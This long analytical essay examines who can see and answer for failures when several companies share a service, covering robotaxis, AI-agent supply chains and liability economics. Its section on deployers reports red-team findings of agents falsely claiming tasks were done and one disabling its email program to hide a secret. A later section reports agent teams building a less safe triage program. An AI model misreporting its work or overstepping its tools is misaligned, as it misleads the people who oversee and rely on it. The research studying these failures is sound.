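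After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and went back to two people in each car. It also moved its radar to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber and Volvo could therefore have solved the conflict between the two braking systems earlier.

In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes the long debate over who was at fault, which ended five years after the crash when the vehicle's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber alone had made nearly all the important decisions, yet it still had trouble seeing how they fitted together.

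### What each AI company can see

The Tempe investigators could work out what happened because a single car held most of the evidence, but evidence about an AI agent is more scattered. When a shop's agent issues a refund, the model only writes a request. A surrounding program, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. If the shop runs the harness itself, only the shop and its bank have records of whether any money moved.

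How much the other companies can see depends on the model and where the shop rents it. The table compares two hosts, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, under their standard terms.

| | Model developer | Cloud host | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs, Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock | Nothing | Keeps them for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them | Everything it sends and receives |
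| Prompts and outputs, an OpenAI model on Foundry | Nothing | Scans them, and its staff may review flagged ones | Everything it sends and receives |
| Prompts and outputs, Claude on Foundry | Processes them, and its safety staff may review flagged ones | Provides the computers, but leaves the data processing to Anthropic | Everything it sends and receives |
| Tool actions | The request and the reported result, if it can see prompts and outputs | The request and the reported result, if it can see prompts and outputs | The request and its own record of the action |
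| Consequences | Only what somebody tells it | Only what somebody tells it | Its own records and complaints, but perhaps not harm to outsiders |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, copies each developer's model into accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Customers who want Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must let Amazon keep and review their data, as AWS's *Data retention* explains, but Amazon doesn't pass it on to Anthropic. Amazon keeps no customer data for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

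On Foundry, Microsoft does not share prompts and outputs with OpenAI, and only authorised Microsoft employees can read those its monitoring flags. But Anthropic itself runs Claude there, on Microsoft's computers, so flagged content is handled differently. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's safety staff may receive it even if the customer chooses the "Hosted on Azure" option. A business that moves its agent to another host may therefore change which company can notice a problem, perhaps without realising it.

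A deployer can see the most, but it can still be misled if it trusts the agent's own reports. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave in a live test environment. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email program to protect a secret, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. Because agents can wrongly report success, a business should check its payment records to confirm a refund instead of asking its agent. The researchers were looking for failures, so their study doesn't show how common these are.

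### Why the companies see so little

The limits exist mainly to protect privacy, since prompts may contain medical notes, bank details or trade secrets. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* explained that regulated companies and European organisations used Bedrock precisely because developers never saw their data. Its complaint dates from June 2026, when Amazon introduced new data terms for Claude Fable 5. Amazon still has an old setting that permits sharing data with developers, but now states that it shares nothing under it.

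The argument for keeping data is that some misuse is invisible in a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Each version may look odd but harmless. Anthropic therefore requires data from its most capable models to be kept for 30 days on every host. On its own service, staff can't read the data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged conversations, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. OpenAI also believes it needs to see activity over time to detect some risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

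Many customers objected to the data retention rule. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule (TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*, 2026). Anthropic consulted more than 100 business customers and found that many, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models that required data retention (CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

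Anthropic and OpenAI are now both trying to find patterns without reading their customers' data. Anthropic's new Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets the records stay in customer-controlled storage. Alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. OpenAI's system would instead send OpenAI a narrow warning without the prompts that triggered it.

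An alert that goes only to the customer works well if someone has stolen an employee's password, but badly if the customer is misusing the model. It also makes the developer less likely to find an ordinary fault that each customer has seen only once, unless those customers report it. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single company in the supply chain has a complete picture, and the hosts' documentation supports this.

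### Claude, Maven and the school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir that helps it choose what to strike, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

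The cause is in dispute. Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Claude's part is even less clear. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but that doesn't establish that anyone used Claude to choose or check this target. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision.

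Amodei's statement is convenient for Anthropic but plausible. Judge Lin later noted that it was undisputed that Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude. If so, Anthropic could not tell from its own records whether its model had contributed to the deaths, and it would have to rely on the Pentagon or Palantir to learn of any error it should correct.

A human decision is a safeguard only if the person has the time and information to disagree. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many people may have shared the work. An interface hazard could arise in such a system if a database held an old but correctly filed record of a building, a model summarised it accurately, and an officer approved the target based on the summary. It is not known whether anything like this happened in Minab, and the reports of ignored warnings suggest that some people may have seen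 the danger.

### Audits of airline partners

Airlines have tried to see more of the system by inspecting each other. In 1999 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general criticised the department for paying too little attention to safety when it approved code-shares with foreign airlines. From 2000, the department made US airlines audit their foreign partners. The airlines' trade body, IATA, later created a standard audit that airlines could share, so that a carrier with ten partners does not need ten inspections.

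IATA regularly reports lower accident rates for the airlines on its audit register. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the audits reduce accidents, because well-run airlines are more likely to join the register.

The foreign programme doesn't cover domestic partners such as Colgan, which already hold an FAA certificate. Some large airlines audited these partners anyway, and United told Congress that it had found shortcomings. Auditors at Colgan might well have noticed that its pilots did not practise recovering from a full stall, because they could have learned that from the training manual.

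Audits are much less suited to finding dangers that the auditor helps create. A large airline may examine its partner's rules on pilot fatigue without asking whether its own schedule and payments for punctuality encourage tired crews to fly. In 2013, the inspector general criticized the FAA for the same gap, since the FAA did not review the contracts between the airlines for safety.

Uber could inspect Avomo's depots in the same way, but it would need outside experts to judge Waymo's software. It should also ask Waymo and Avomo how its dispatching affects them.

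### One safety case for the whole service

A joint safety case would require the companies to argue together that the complete service is safe. Each would provide evidence for its own part and state what it assumes about the others. For example, Waymo might assume that passengers can reach the car without crossing a busy road, and Uber would then have to show that its app ensures this. If Uber couldn't, the companies would have found the hazard outside the bar while preparing the safety case.

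ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronics, already requires a carmaker and its supplier to agree in writing on which of them does each piece of safety work. Lucid's contract with Uber is less demanding. Nuro writes the safety case, but the contract's public text doesn't show whether Uber must tell Nuro how it will dispatch the cars.

A shared document can also give everyone false confidence. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot-air pipe. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and that QinetiQ had supported approval without checking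 the work properly. The ministry's team had failed to manage the safety case. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case, and each relied on another to be careful. A joint safety case therefore needs someone with both the expertise and the right to reject it. It also needs revision whenever a company changes its part, which could be often, since Waymo, for example, may update its software many times in a year. Nimrod is only one case, and work on other safety cases has no doubt uncovered hazards that never became news.

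### Records that several companies can compare

Shared logs are useful after something has gone wrong. If Uber, Avomo and Waymo had all filed their records under the same trip number, it would have been easy to compare the passenger's message, the scrape and the jolt from the 9.40 ride. Each company could keep its own records and release only those for that trip, which would protect other passengers' privacy.

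Hu and colleagues want something more ambitious for AI agents. A provenance record would trace every step of a task to the model, tool or instruction behind it, and to the company responsible for that component. They define a company's causal contribution to a harm as

$$\kappa = \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{what happened}] - \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{the same events without the company's relevant decisions}]$$

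In the earlier example, the software commands hard braking and the brake controller responds slightly too late. Suppose this combination had an 80% chance of causing a crash, and that either earlier braking by Nuro's software or a faster response from Lucid's brakes would have cut the chance to 10%. Each company's contribution is then 0.8 minus 0.1, or 0.7. The two contributions add up to 1.4, more than the total risk of 0.8, because either company could have prevented most of the risk. Interface hazards often have this pattern, which is one reason that "the other company could have stopped it" is a poor defence.

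Hu and colleagues then ask whether each company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If both could, Nuro and Lucid would bear equal responsibility. If only Nuro could, Lucid would bear none. If neither could, responsibility would pass to institutions, such as regulators and standards bodies, that had the power to close the gap but didn't.

The formula clarifies what the companies disagree about but doesn't settle it. Hu and colleagues accept that the second probability is always an estimate, because nobody can observe whether a crash would have happened with different software. They present preliminary experiments as evidence that a system can estimate contributions while an agent is still working, early enough to intervene.

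They also call provenance "the only viable basis" for making responsibility enforceable. That goes too far, because courts assigned responsibility for accidents long before detailed logs existed. Records also don't protect anyone if nobody reviews them. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had video of its operators, but managers seldom watched it.

### A safety lead for a team of AI agents

If records help only when somebody is responsible for using them, an obvious remedy is to appoint that person. Some experimental evidence now supports this, although it comes from software agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 tasks and found that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

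In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to either exceed the cost limit or leave more than 5% of sepsis cases untreated. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them and discharging everyone else would have cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

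In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five or less with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a small gap on one task did not guarantee a small gap on the other.

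Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to correct the problem when they did. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage across all the models from 24 points to about four, which was no longer statistically significant. The explanation fit the results of the news task less well.

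Group chats and peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system also failed to bring the teams level with the single agent. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole system and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams close to the single agent's results in every case except the news task with Claude Opus 4.6, where the team remained eight points behind.

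The experiment resembles the robotaxi business in that the coders mostly did the jobs they had been given, and the danger came from gaps between those jobs. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety manager in 2018, and a person with that job might have asked what would stop the car during the one-second delay.

But the agents differed from companies in ways that probably made the remedy work better. They shared a workspace, so the safety lead could read everyone's files and run the finished program, whereas Waymo does not give Uber its code. The lead could also correct a fault in another agent's part, but Lucid can't rewrite Nuro's software. And the agents had no profits or secrets to protect from each other. A company may have a reason not to look closely at its partner's work, because what it learns could trigger a reporting deadline or become evidence against it in court.

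The study also has narrower limits. Every agent ran on a Claude model, and the researchers judged each team by how closely it matched a single agent, even though that agent could make a bad choice.

A safety lead for the Austin service could have the same powers only if Waymo let an outsider change its software, and Waymo would have good reasons to refuse. The companies could more realistically appoint one person with access to all three sets of records and the right to keep a car in the depot until someone answers a question about it. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with such limited powers.

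## Should one company answer for everything

The law could make one company pay for whatever goes wrong with a shared service, instead of appointing a person to watch over it. That company would have a reason to look for dangers in its partners' work as well as its own. In spring 2026, the newsletter Changing Lanes proposed that states refuse a robotaxi permit to any company that does not accept full liability for incidents that happen while its driving system is in control. No state had adopted this rule at the time. Texas's new permit scheme requires insurance, a recording device and a plan for emergency crews, but no promise about liability.

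### The case for a single company

The case for making the autonomy vendor answer for everything has four premises:

1. An injured person should not have to work out which company made the mistake.
2. Only the vendor can correct the way the car drives.
3. The vendor can later recover money from any partner that was at fault.
4. A vendor that trusts its system will accept these terms, so a refusal is a warning.

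*Benavides v. Tesla* shows why an injured person benefits from having one defendant. In 2019, a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran a stop sign in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. In 2025, a jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. According to Changing Lanes, Tesla therefore owed about $42.5 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The driver's share was more than $86 million, which very few private motorists could pay.

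An injured person needs one party to pay the claim, but that doesn't require making one company responsible for everything. The Montreal Convention lets a passenger choose which of two airlines to claim against, and a British insurer pays the injured person first and claims against the companies afterwards.

Only the vendor can correct the driving, but many dangers have nothing to do with driving decisions. Waymo, for example, cannot tighten a wheel bearing in a depot that another company runs. Platforms may also prevent some crashes by turning away vendors that aren't ready. Uber (2026) reviews each partner's safety plan before the partner's vehicles join the app. It judges each plan on its own terms rather than against a single standard, so outsiders can't easily tell how demanding the review is.

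How much the accountable company can recover from its partners depends on their contracts and on whether the partners can pay. A liability cap like the one between Lucid and Uber could leave the accountable company with most of the loss, even when its partner made the mistake.

A regulator could treat a company's acceptance of liability as a sign of confidence without understanding the software, but outsiders can misread what the company has accepted. In March 2022, the motoring press reported that Mercedes-Benz would take legal responsibility while its Drive Pilot system was driving. Changing Lanes accepted this until Phil Koopman pointed out in 2023 that Mercedes had committed itself only to liability for defects, which the law imposed anyway. Making liability a permit condition would avoid this confusion because the regulator would write the terms. It would still not show whether a vendor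 with almost no money is confident in its system, because such a vendor can accept unlimited liability and never pay most of it.

### Paying for what a company cannot control

Reed and colleagues object that making one company responsible for everything leaves it liable for things it can neither know nor control. They would divide responsibility according to how much each company contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. The business using the AI would still have the main responsibility. Microsoft, which hosts AI models, funded the research, but the proposal would give suppliers like it more duties.

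Holding one company responsible for another's mistakes is harder to justify for punishment than for compensation. It would be unfair to fine Waymo because an Avomo mechanic had falsified a tyre check. Making Waymo compensate a cyclist injured as a result is more like making it buy insurance, since it can include the expected cost in its prices. Employers already pay for many staff mistakes that no employer could have foreseen. But making a company pay for a danger it can't reduce improves safety only if it can put pressure on the company that can.

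Small vendors may also struggle to get insurance. Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor raised this concern in 2012, warning that strict manufacturer liability could keep new companies out of the market. Changing Lanes replies that experts made similar predictions in 1993 about technologies such as adaptive cruise control, which spread anyway. That is somewhat reassuring, but those technologies left a human driver to share the blame. Changing Lanes also argues that insurers can price a liability accepted in advance more easily than an unpredictable verdict. Accepting liability does settle who pays, but insurers must still estimate how much a jury will award.

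With AI agents, too, people disagree about which company should be accountable. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) argues that the agent's owner is ultimately responsible, because the owner's program could have rejected whatever the model proposed.

The reasoning identifies a real point of control, since the shop in the earlier examples can block a refund that the model recommends. But a company that can refuse a recommendation can't necessarily tell when it is wrong. Burgess also gives the end user "final responsibility" for choosing to use the service, and the same logic would make a robotaxi passenger responsible for getting in. Burgess does accept that a complicated case may end in a compromise between several parties, and that negligence can shift the blame.

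### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The loss should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost.

Suppose Avomo could catch a failing wheel bearing with a $50 inspection, while Waymo would need a $5,000 vibration sensor in every car. Avomo should bear the loss from failed bearings because it can catch them for less. If the software misreads a traffic light, Waymo should bear the loss because no depot inspection would prevent the error. A court does not have to decide exactly what precautions either company should have taken, because each company pays for both its precautions and its accidents and can work that out for itself.

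This rule gives each company a reason to deal with the dangers it understands best. But an injured person may have to find out what failed before knowing whom to sue. The rule also works less well when two companies could each take a worthwhile precaution, because the prospect of bearing the loss should then influence both.

### How splitting the loss can leave nobody careful

Suppose a crash would cost $10 million and has a 3% chance each year, for an expected annual loss of $300,000. The vendor can cut that chance by one percentage point if it spends $60,000 a year on better software tests. The operator can cut it by another point if it spends the same amount on better inspections. Each precaution saves $100,000 a year in expected loss, so both are worth taking. Together they would reduce the total annual cost, including the precautions, from $300,000 to $220,000.

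Now suppose the companies agree to split any loss equally. If the vendor pays for its tests, half of the $100,000 saving goes to the operator. The vendor would be spending $60,000 to save itself $50,000, so it doesn't run the tests. The operator makes the same calculation about its inspections and skips them, so the chance of a crash stays at 3%.

No split of the loss makes both companies take precautions, because each acts only if it bears more than 60% of the loss and the two shares add up to 100%. With a 70–30 split, only the company bearing 70% takes its precaution. Making the vendor answer for everything has the same effect, because the operator bears none of the loss and so saves nothing by inspecting the cars.

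The problem gets worse as more companies join. Suppose there are $n$ companies, each with a precaution that costs $c$ and saves $b$. Company $i$, with a share $s_i$ of the loss, acts only if $s_i b > c$. All of them act only if

$$1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i > n\,\frac{c}{b}$$

When two companies split losses in fixed shares, a precaution must cost less than half of what it saves for both to have a reason to take it. With three companies, it must cost less than a third, so no fixed split would give all three a reason to spend $40,000 each to save $100,000 each.

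The economist Bengt Holmström proved a more general result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He considered a team whose members divide everything they jointly produce, when nobody can observe how much each member contributed. If members can adjust their effort by small amounts, no way of dividing the output gives all of them a reason to make the right effort. The same problem applies to safety. A company should keep spending until its last dollar prevents one dollar of loss, but a company that bears half of the loss gains only 50 cents from that dollar, so it stops too early. For all three companies to spend the right amount, each would have to bear the whole loss, and together they would pay three times the loss.

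One of Holmström's solutions is to let the companies' shares of the loss add up to more than the whole loss, with an outsider taking the surplus. For instance, after every crash the vendor and operator could each pay $5 million to the injured person and a $2 million fine to the state. Each would lose $7 million in a crash, so its precaution would save it $70,000, more than the $60,000 cost. The state would not need to know who had been careful. However, fines that apply even to careful companies give both another reason to hide a crash.

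### Looking at who took care

A negligence rule can solve the problem without a fine. Under one such rule, the injured person always receives full compensation. If only one of the two companies was careless, it pays the full amount. If both or neither were careless, they split the cost equally.

The table compares this rule with a fixed equal split. Each figure is a company's expected annual cost, including any precaution it takes.

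| What the companies do | Fixed equal split | Careless company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | $110,000 each | $110,000 each |
| Only one takes care | Careful company $160,000; careless company $100,000 | Careful company $60,000; careless company $200,000 |
| Neither takes care | $150,000 each | $150,000 each |

Under the fixed split, a company saves $10,000 by being careless whatever its partner does, so each ends up paying $150,000 when it could have paid $110,000. Under the negligence rule, taking care is cheaper for each company whatever the other does. A company that skips its precaution while its partner takes care faces a 2% chance of paying the whole $10 million loss.

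Holmström's result does not rule out the negligence rule, because he assumed that nobody could see who had contributed what. The rule therefore works only if a court can see who took care.

The court only has to identify the careless company some of the time. Suppose it splits the loss equally when it can't. A company with a careful partner would pay $110,000 a year if it took care. If it didn't, it would pay $100,000 plus another $1,000 for every percentage point of cases in which the court found out. In this example, taking care would be cheaper if the court found out in more than 10% of cases. If the court sometimes blamed the careful company by mistake, the share of cases with correct findings would have to exceed the share with mistaken ones by more than 10 percentage points. If the precaution cost $90,000, that margin would have to exceed 40 points.

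Some precautions are much easier to check than others. A depot's records can show whether someone measured a tyre, but it is harder to show that a vendor should have tested its software on one more kind of junction. Good provenance records would help a court see what happened, but the court would still have to decide what a careful company would have done.

Courts also tend to ask how carefully a company carried out an activity, and much less often whether it should have done less of it. The economist Steven Shavell made this point in 1980. If Uber sends robotaxis out on an icy night, a court may examine the cars' tyres and software without asking whether some of the trips were worth the risk. A company that pays for every crash has to consider the number of trips too.

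### A vendor that cannot pay

These calculations assume the companies can pay. Suppose the vendor has only $2 million. It cannot lose more than that in a crash, so its precaution saves it at most $20,000 a year. It won't spend $60,000 on the precaution under any of the rules in the next table, even one that makes it liable for the full $10 million.

The table assumes that the operator can pay, that two companies are equally to blame whenever both are liable, and that the companies have not privately agreed on precautions.

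| Rule | What the injured person receives | What its precaution saves the operator | Yearly chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate equal shares | $7 million | $50,000 | 3% |
| Joint and several liability | $10 million | $80,000 | 2% |
| The vendor answers for everything | $2 million | Nothing | 3% |
| The operator answers for everything | $10 million | $100,000 | 2% |

With separate shares, the vendor owes $5 million but pays only $2 million, and the injured person bears the other $3 million. Joint and several liability makes the operator cover that $3 million, so the injured person is fully compensated. In this example, the operator then loses $8 million in a crash instead of $5 million, which makes its precaution worth taking and a crash less likely.

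Joint and several liability applies only to companies that are each liable. If liability requires fault and the operator took every reasonable precaution, the operator owes nothing and the injured person can collect only the vendor's $2 million. The operator could also fairly object to a rule that made it pay $8 million for a crash that was half its fault.

The worst result in the table comes from making the vendor answer for everything. This seriously weakens the case for treating a vendor's promise to accept liability as proof of confidence. A state that requires such a promise should also require the vendor to show that it has the money or insurance to keep it.

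Compulsory insurance ensures that the injured person receives the money. It also restores the vendor's reason to take care if the insurer can check the vendor's precautions and charge it less for taking them. Uber offers a programme that covers vehicle manufacturers, driving-system providers, owners and fleet managers in a single policy, which could spare an injured person a long argument between several insurers. But if the price depended only on the fleet's total crashes, and the companies split it in fixed shares, each company would again have too little reason to take care, because it would receive only part of the saving from its own precautions.

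### Whether the companies can bargain

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase gave a reason to worry less about which company is liable. If bargaining costs nothing, the companies can agree on sensible precautions whichever one is liable. Suppose a wealthy vendor is liable for everything, and inspections by the operator would save the vendor $100,000 but cost the operator $60,000. The vendor could pay the operator $80,000 to carry them out, leaving both companies $20,000 better off.

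Calabresi argued that when it is unclear who can prevent an accident most cheaply, the law can put the loss on the party best able to bargain with the others. This favours holding a large vendor or platform liable rather than a small depot company.

The bargain fails if the vendor can't check whether the operator inspected the cars. It also fails if the vendor is nearly insolvent, because a company with $2 million to lose would offer at most $20,000 for inspections that cost $60,000. Future victims have no part in the negotiations, so the two companies could save money at their expense by putting all the liability in a subsidiary with few assets.

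A company also can't easily request information about a risk it has never heard of, as Reed and colleagues point out. They describe one remedy from British finance, where the regulator requires firms that outsource important work to get certain promises from their suppliers, including that they will disclose serious problems and give auditors access. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms. Developers may resist similar terms for AI agents, because they can't easily make promises about behaviour they can't predict.

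Timing causes another difficulty. In Zhang and Xu's model, the user, the agent's developer and the website each invest before they bargain over the gains, and no contract can specify those investments. Each party's share depends on what it adds to every possible combination of the three, so if all three are essential, each gets a third. A developer would therefore not spend $60,000 on a safety improvement worth $100,000, because it would receive only about $33,000 of that value. The bargaining that was supposed to solve Holmström's problem recreates it in this case.

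### What the ride-hailing platforms want

Uber's policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) argues that "accountable parties should be clear from day one". It also says that responsibility extends beyond manufacturers, mainly meaning that cities and companies must plan together for roadworks, emergencies and depots. It doesn't propose who should pay for a crash. In Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push*, Uber's director of autonomous vehicle policy said the company would not succeed in cities such as Boston and New York unless it engaged with the "tough issues".

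Uber's lobbying on liability is much more specific. *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook* (Short, 2026) reported that Uber and Lyft supported an amendment to a federal transport bill that would shield them from many claims over crashes and assaults. A House committee passed the amendment by 35 votes to 30 in May 2026. It would stop states from treating the platforms as common carriers, though a platform could still be liable for gross negligence or criminal conduct. An Uber spokesperson argued that people often sue the company because of its high insurance cover, even when they do not allege that it was at fault.

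That complaint has some basis. Joint and several liability encourages claimants to pursue the company with the most money, as with the operator that pays $8 million in the example. But a platform broadly shielded from liability would have less reason to check its partners. Opponents in Congress argued, in a statement published by Rep. Tran's office, that Americans should keep the right to sue a ride-hailing company that fails to protect its customers. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by November campaigners were petitioning Democrats to abandon the wider transport bill.

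It is unclear how much the shield would help Uber with robotaxis. *Amendment Offered by Mr. Fong of California* (Fong, 2026) ties the protection to a network used by "an app-based driver". A driverless car may have no such driver, so Uber could be less protected when it sends a Waymo than when it sends a person.

Uber has also promoted broader state measures. In March 2026, it was backing a California ballot measure that would limit the medical costs people could recover after a car crash and guarantee them 75% of any payment. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog (2026) argued that this would leave too little to pay a lawyer in many serious cases. The measure would also apply to claims about defective driving software, so it could protect vendors as well as platforms.

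At the same time, Uber has lobbied in Washington, DC, and New Jersey for laws that would make any robotaxi service offer human drivers on the same platform, according to *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (Popa, 2026). One New Jersey draft required human drivers to handle 85% of rides for three years. Uber argues that a mixed service gives drivers time to adapt and keeps rides available when robotaxis can't run. But if such a law pushed vendors onto Uber's app, Uber would have more power to keep unsafe cars off it. That would be a reason to give Uber more responsibility for preventing harm, yet the shield it supports would reduce its liability.

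### One crash and one agent error

The rules are easier to compare using specific accidents. Suppose Avomo sends out a robotaxi with a smeared camera lens. Waymo's software detects that the image is blurred but doesn't slow the car, which hits a pedestrian. Her losses are $3 million. Avomo and Waymo are equally to blame, and Avomo can pay only $1 million.

In the second case, a letting agency uses an AI agent to sort tenants' repair requests. The developer knows that its model sometimes mistakes a new request for a duplicate, but it hasn't told customers. The agency lets the AI agent close requests without a human check. The AI agent closes a report about a faulty gas boiler, and carbon monoxide poisons a tenant, whose losses come to $400,000. The agency is 75% to blame and the developer 25%. The agency has only $100,000 and no insurance.

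The last column of the table assumes that each company answers only for what it could have prevented and pays only its own share.

| | One accountable company | Joint and several liability | Duty by ability to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian receives | $3 million from Waymo | $3 million, with at least $2 million from Waymo | $1.5 million from Waymo and $1 million from Avomo |
| The tenant receives | $100,000 if the agency is accountable, or $400,000 if the developer is | $400,000, with at least $300,000 from the developer | $100,000 from each company |

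Making Waymo accountable gives it a strong reason to improve the software and make sure Avomo cleans the cameras. But Avomo works for Uber, so Waymo would have to arrange this through Uber. Joint and several liability puts direct pressure on both Waymo and Avomo, although Avomo can't lose more than its $1 million. A duty based on each company's ability to prevent harm fits the division of work better, because Avomo is responsible for the smear and Waymo for the car's speed. A photograph could show whether the camera was clean, but the dispute over the software would need experts.

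In the boiler case, the easiest precaution is for someone at the agency to read every request that mentions gas, which might take a few minutes a day. The developer can't do this, so if it alone were accountable, it might forbid customers to use its model for repairs or charge them all more. But the developer could easily have warned its customers about the false duplicates, and it would have no direct reason to do so if only the agency were accountable. The cloud host could hardly have prevented the accident, though a claimant with an unpaid loss might try to sue it too.

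Liability rules also affect what the companies report. If Waymo pays whatever the cause, an Avomo worker can admit to missing the smear without exposing Avomo to a claim from the pedestrian. Waymo would gain little by hiding the cause, although it could still gain by hiding the crash. Joint and several liability gives each company a reason to collect evidence against the other and hide its own mistakes.

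A duty based on what a company knew can discourage it from looking for problems. Reed and colleagues explain that monitoring can create written evidence that a company knew about a problem, when otherwise it would be debatable whether it should have known. The model developer might therefore prefer not to count how often its model mistakes new requests for duplicates. A court could discourage this by holding the developer responsible for what a reasonable check would have found. A separate duty to report, with a penalty for failing to do so regardless of who was to blame, would also help. NHTSA's order already imposes such a duty for Waymo's crash, but no similar order covers the boiler.

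In the robotaxi case, Waymo should probably pay the pedestrian first and then recover Avomo's share according to who took care. She would receive the full $3 million, and Avomo would still stand to lose $1 million if it neglected the cameras. The letting agency is a poor choice to pay first unless it has insurance, and an insurer might well ask who reads the gas reports before agreeing to cover the agency.
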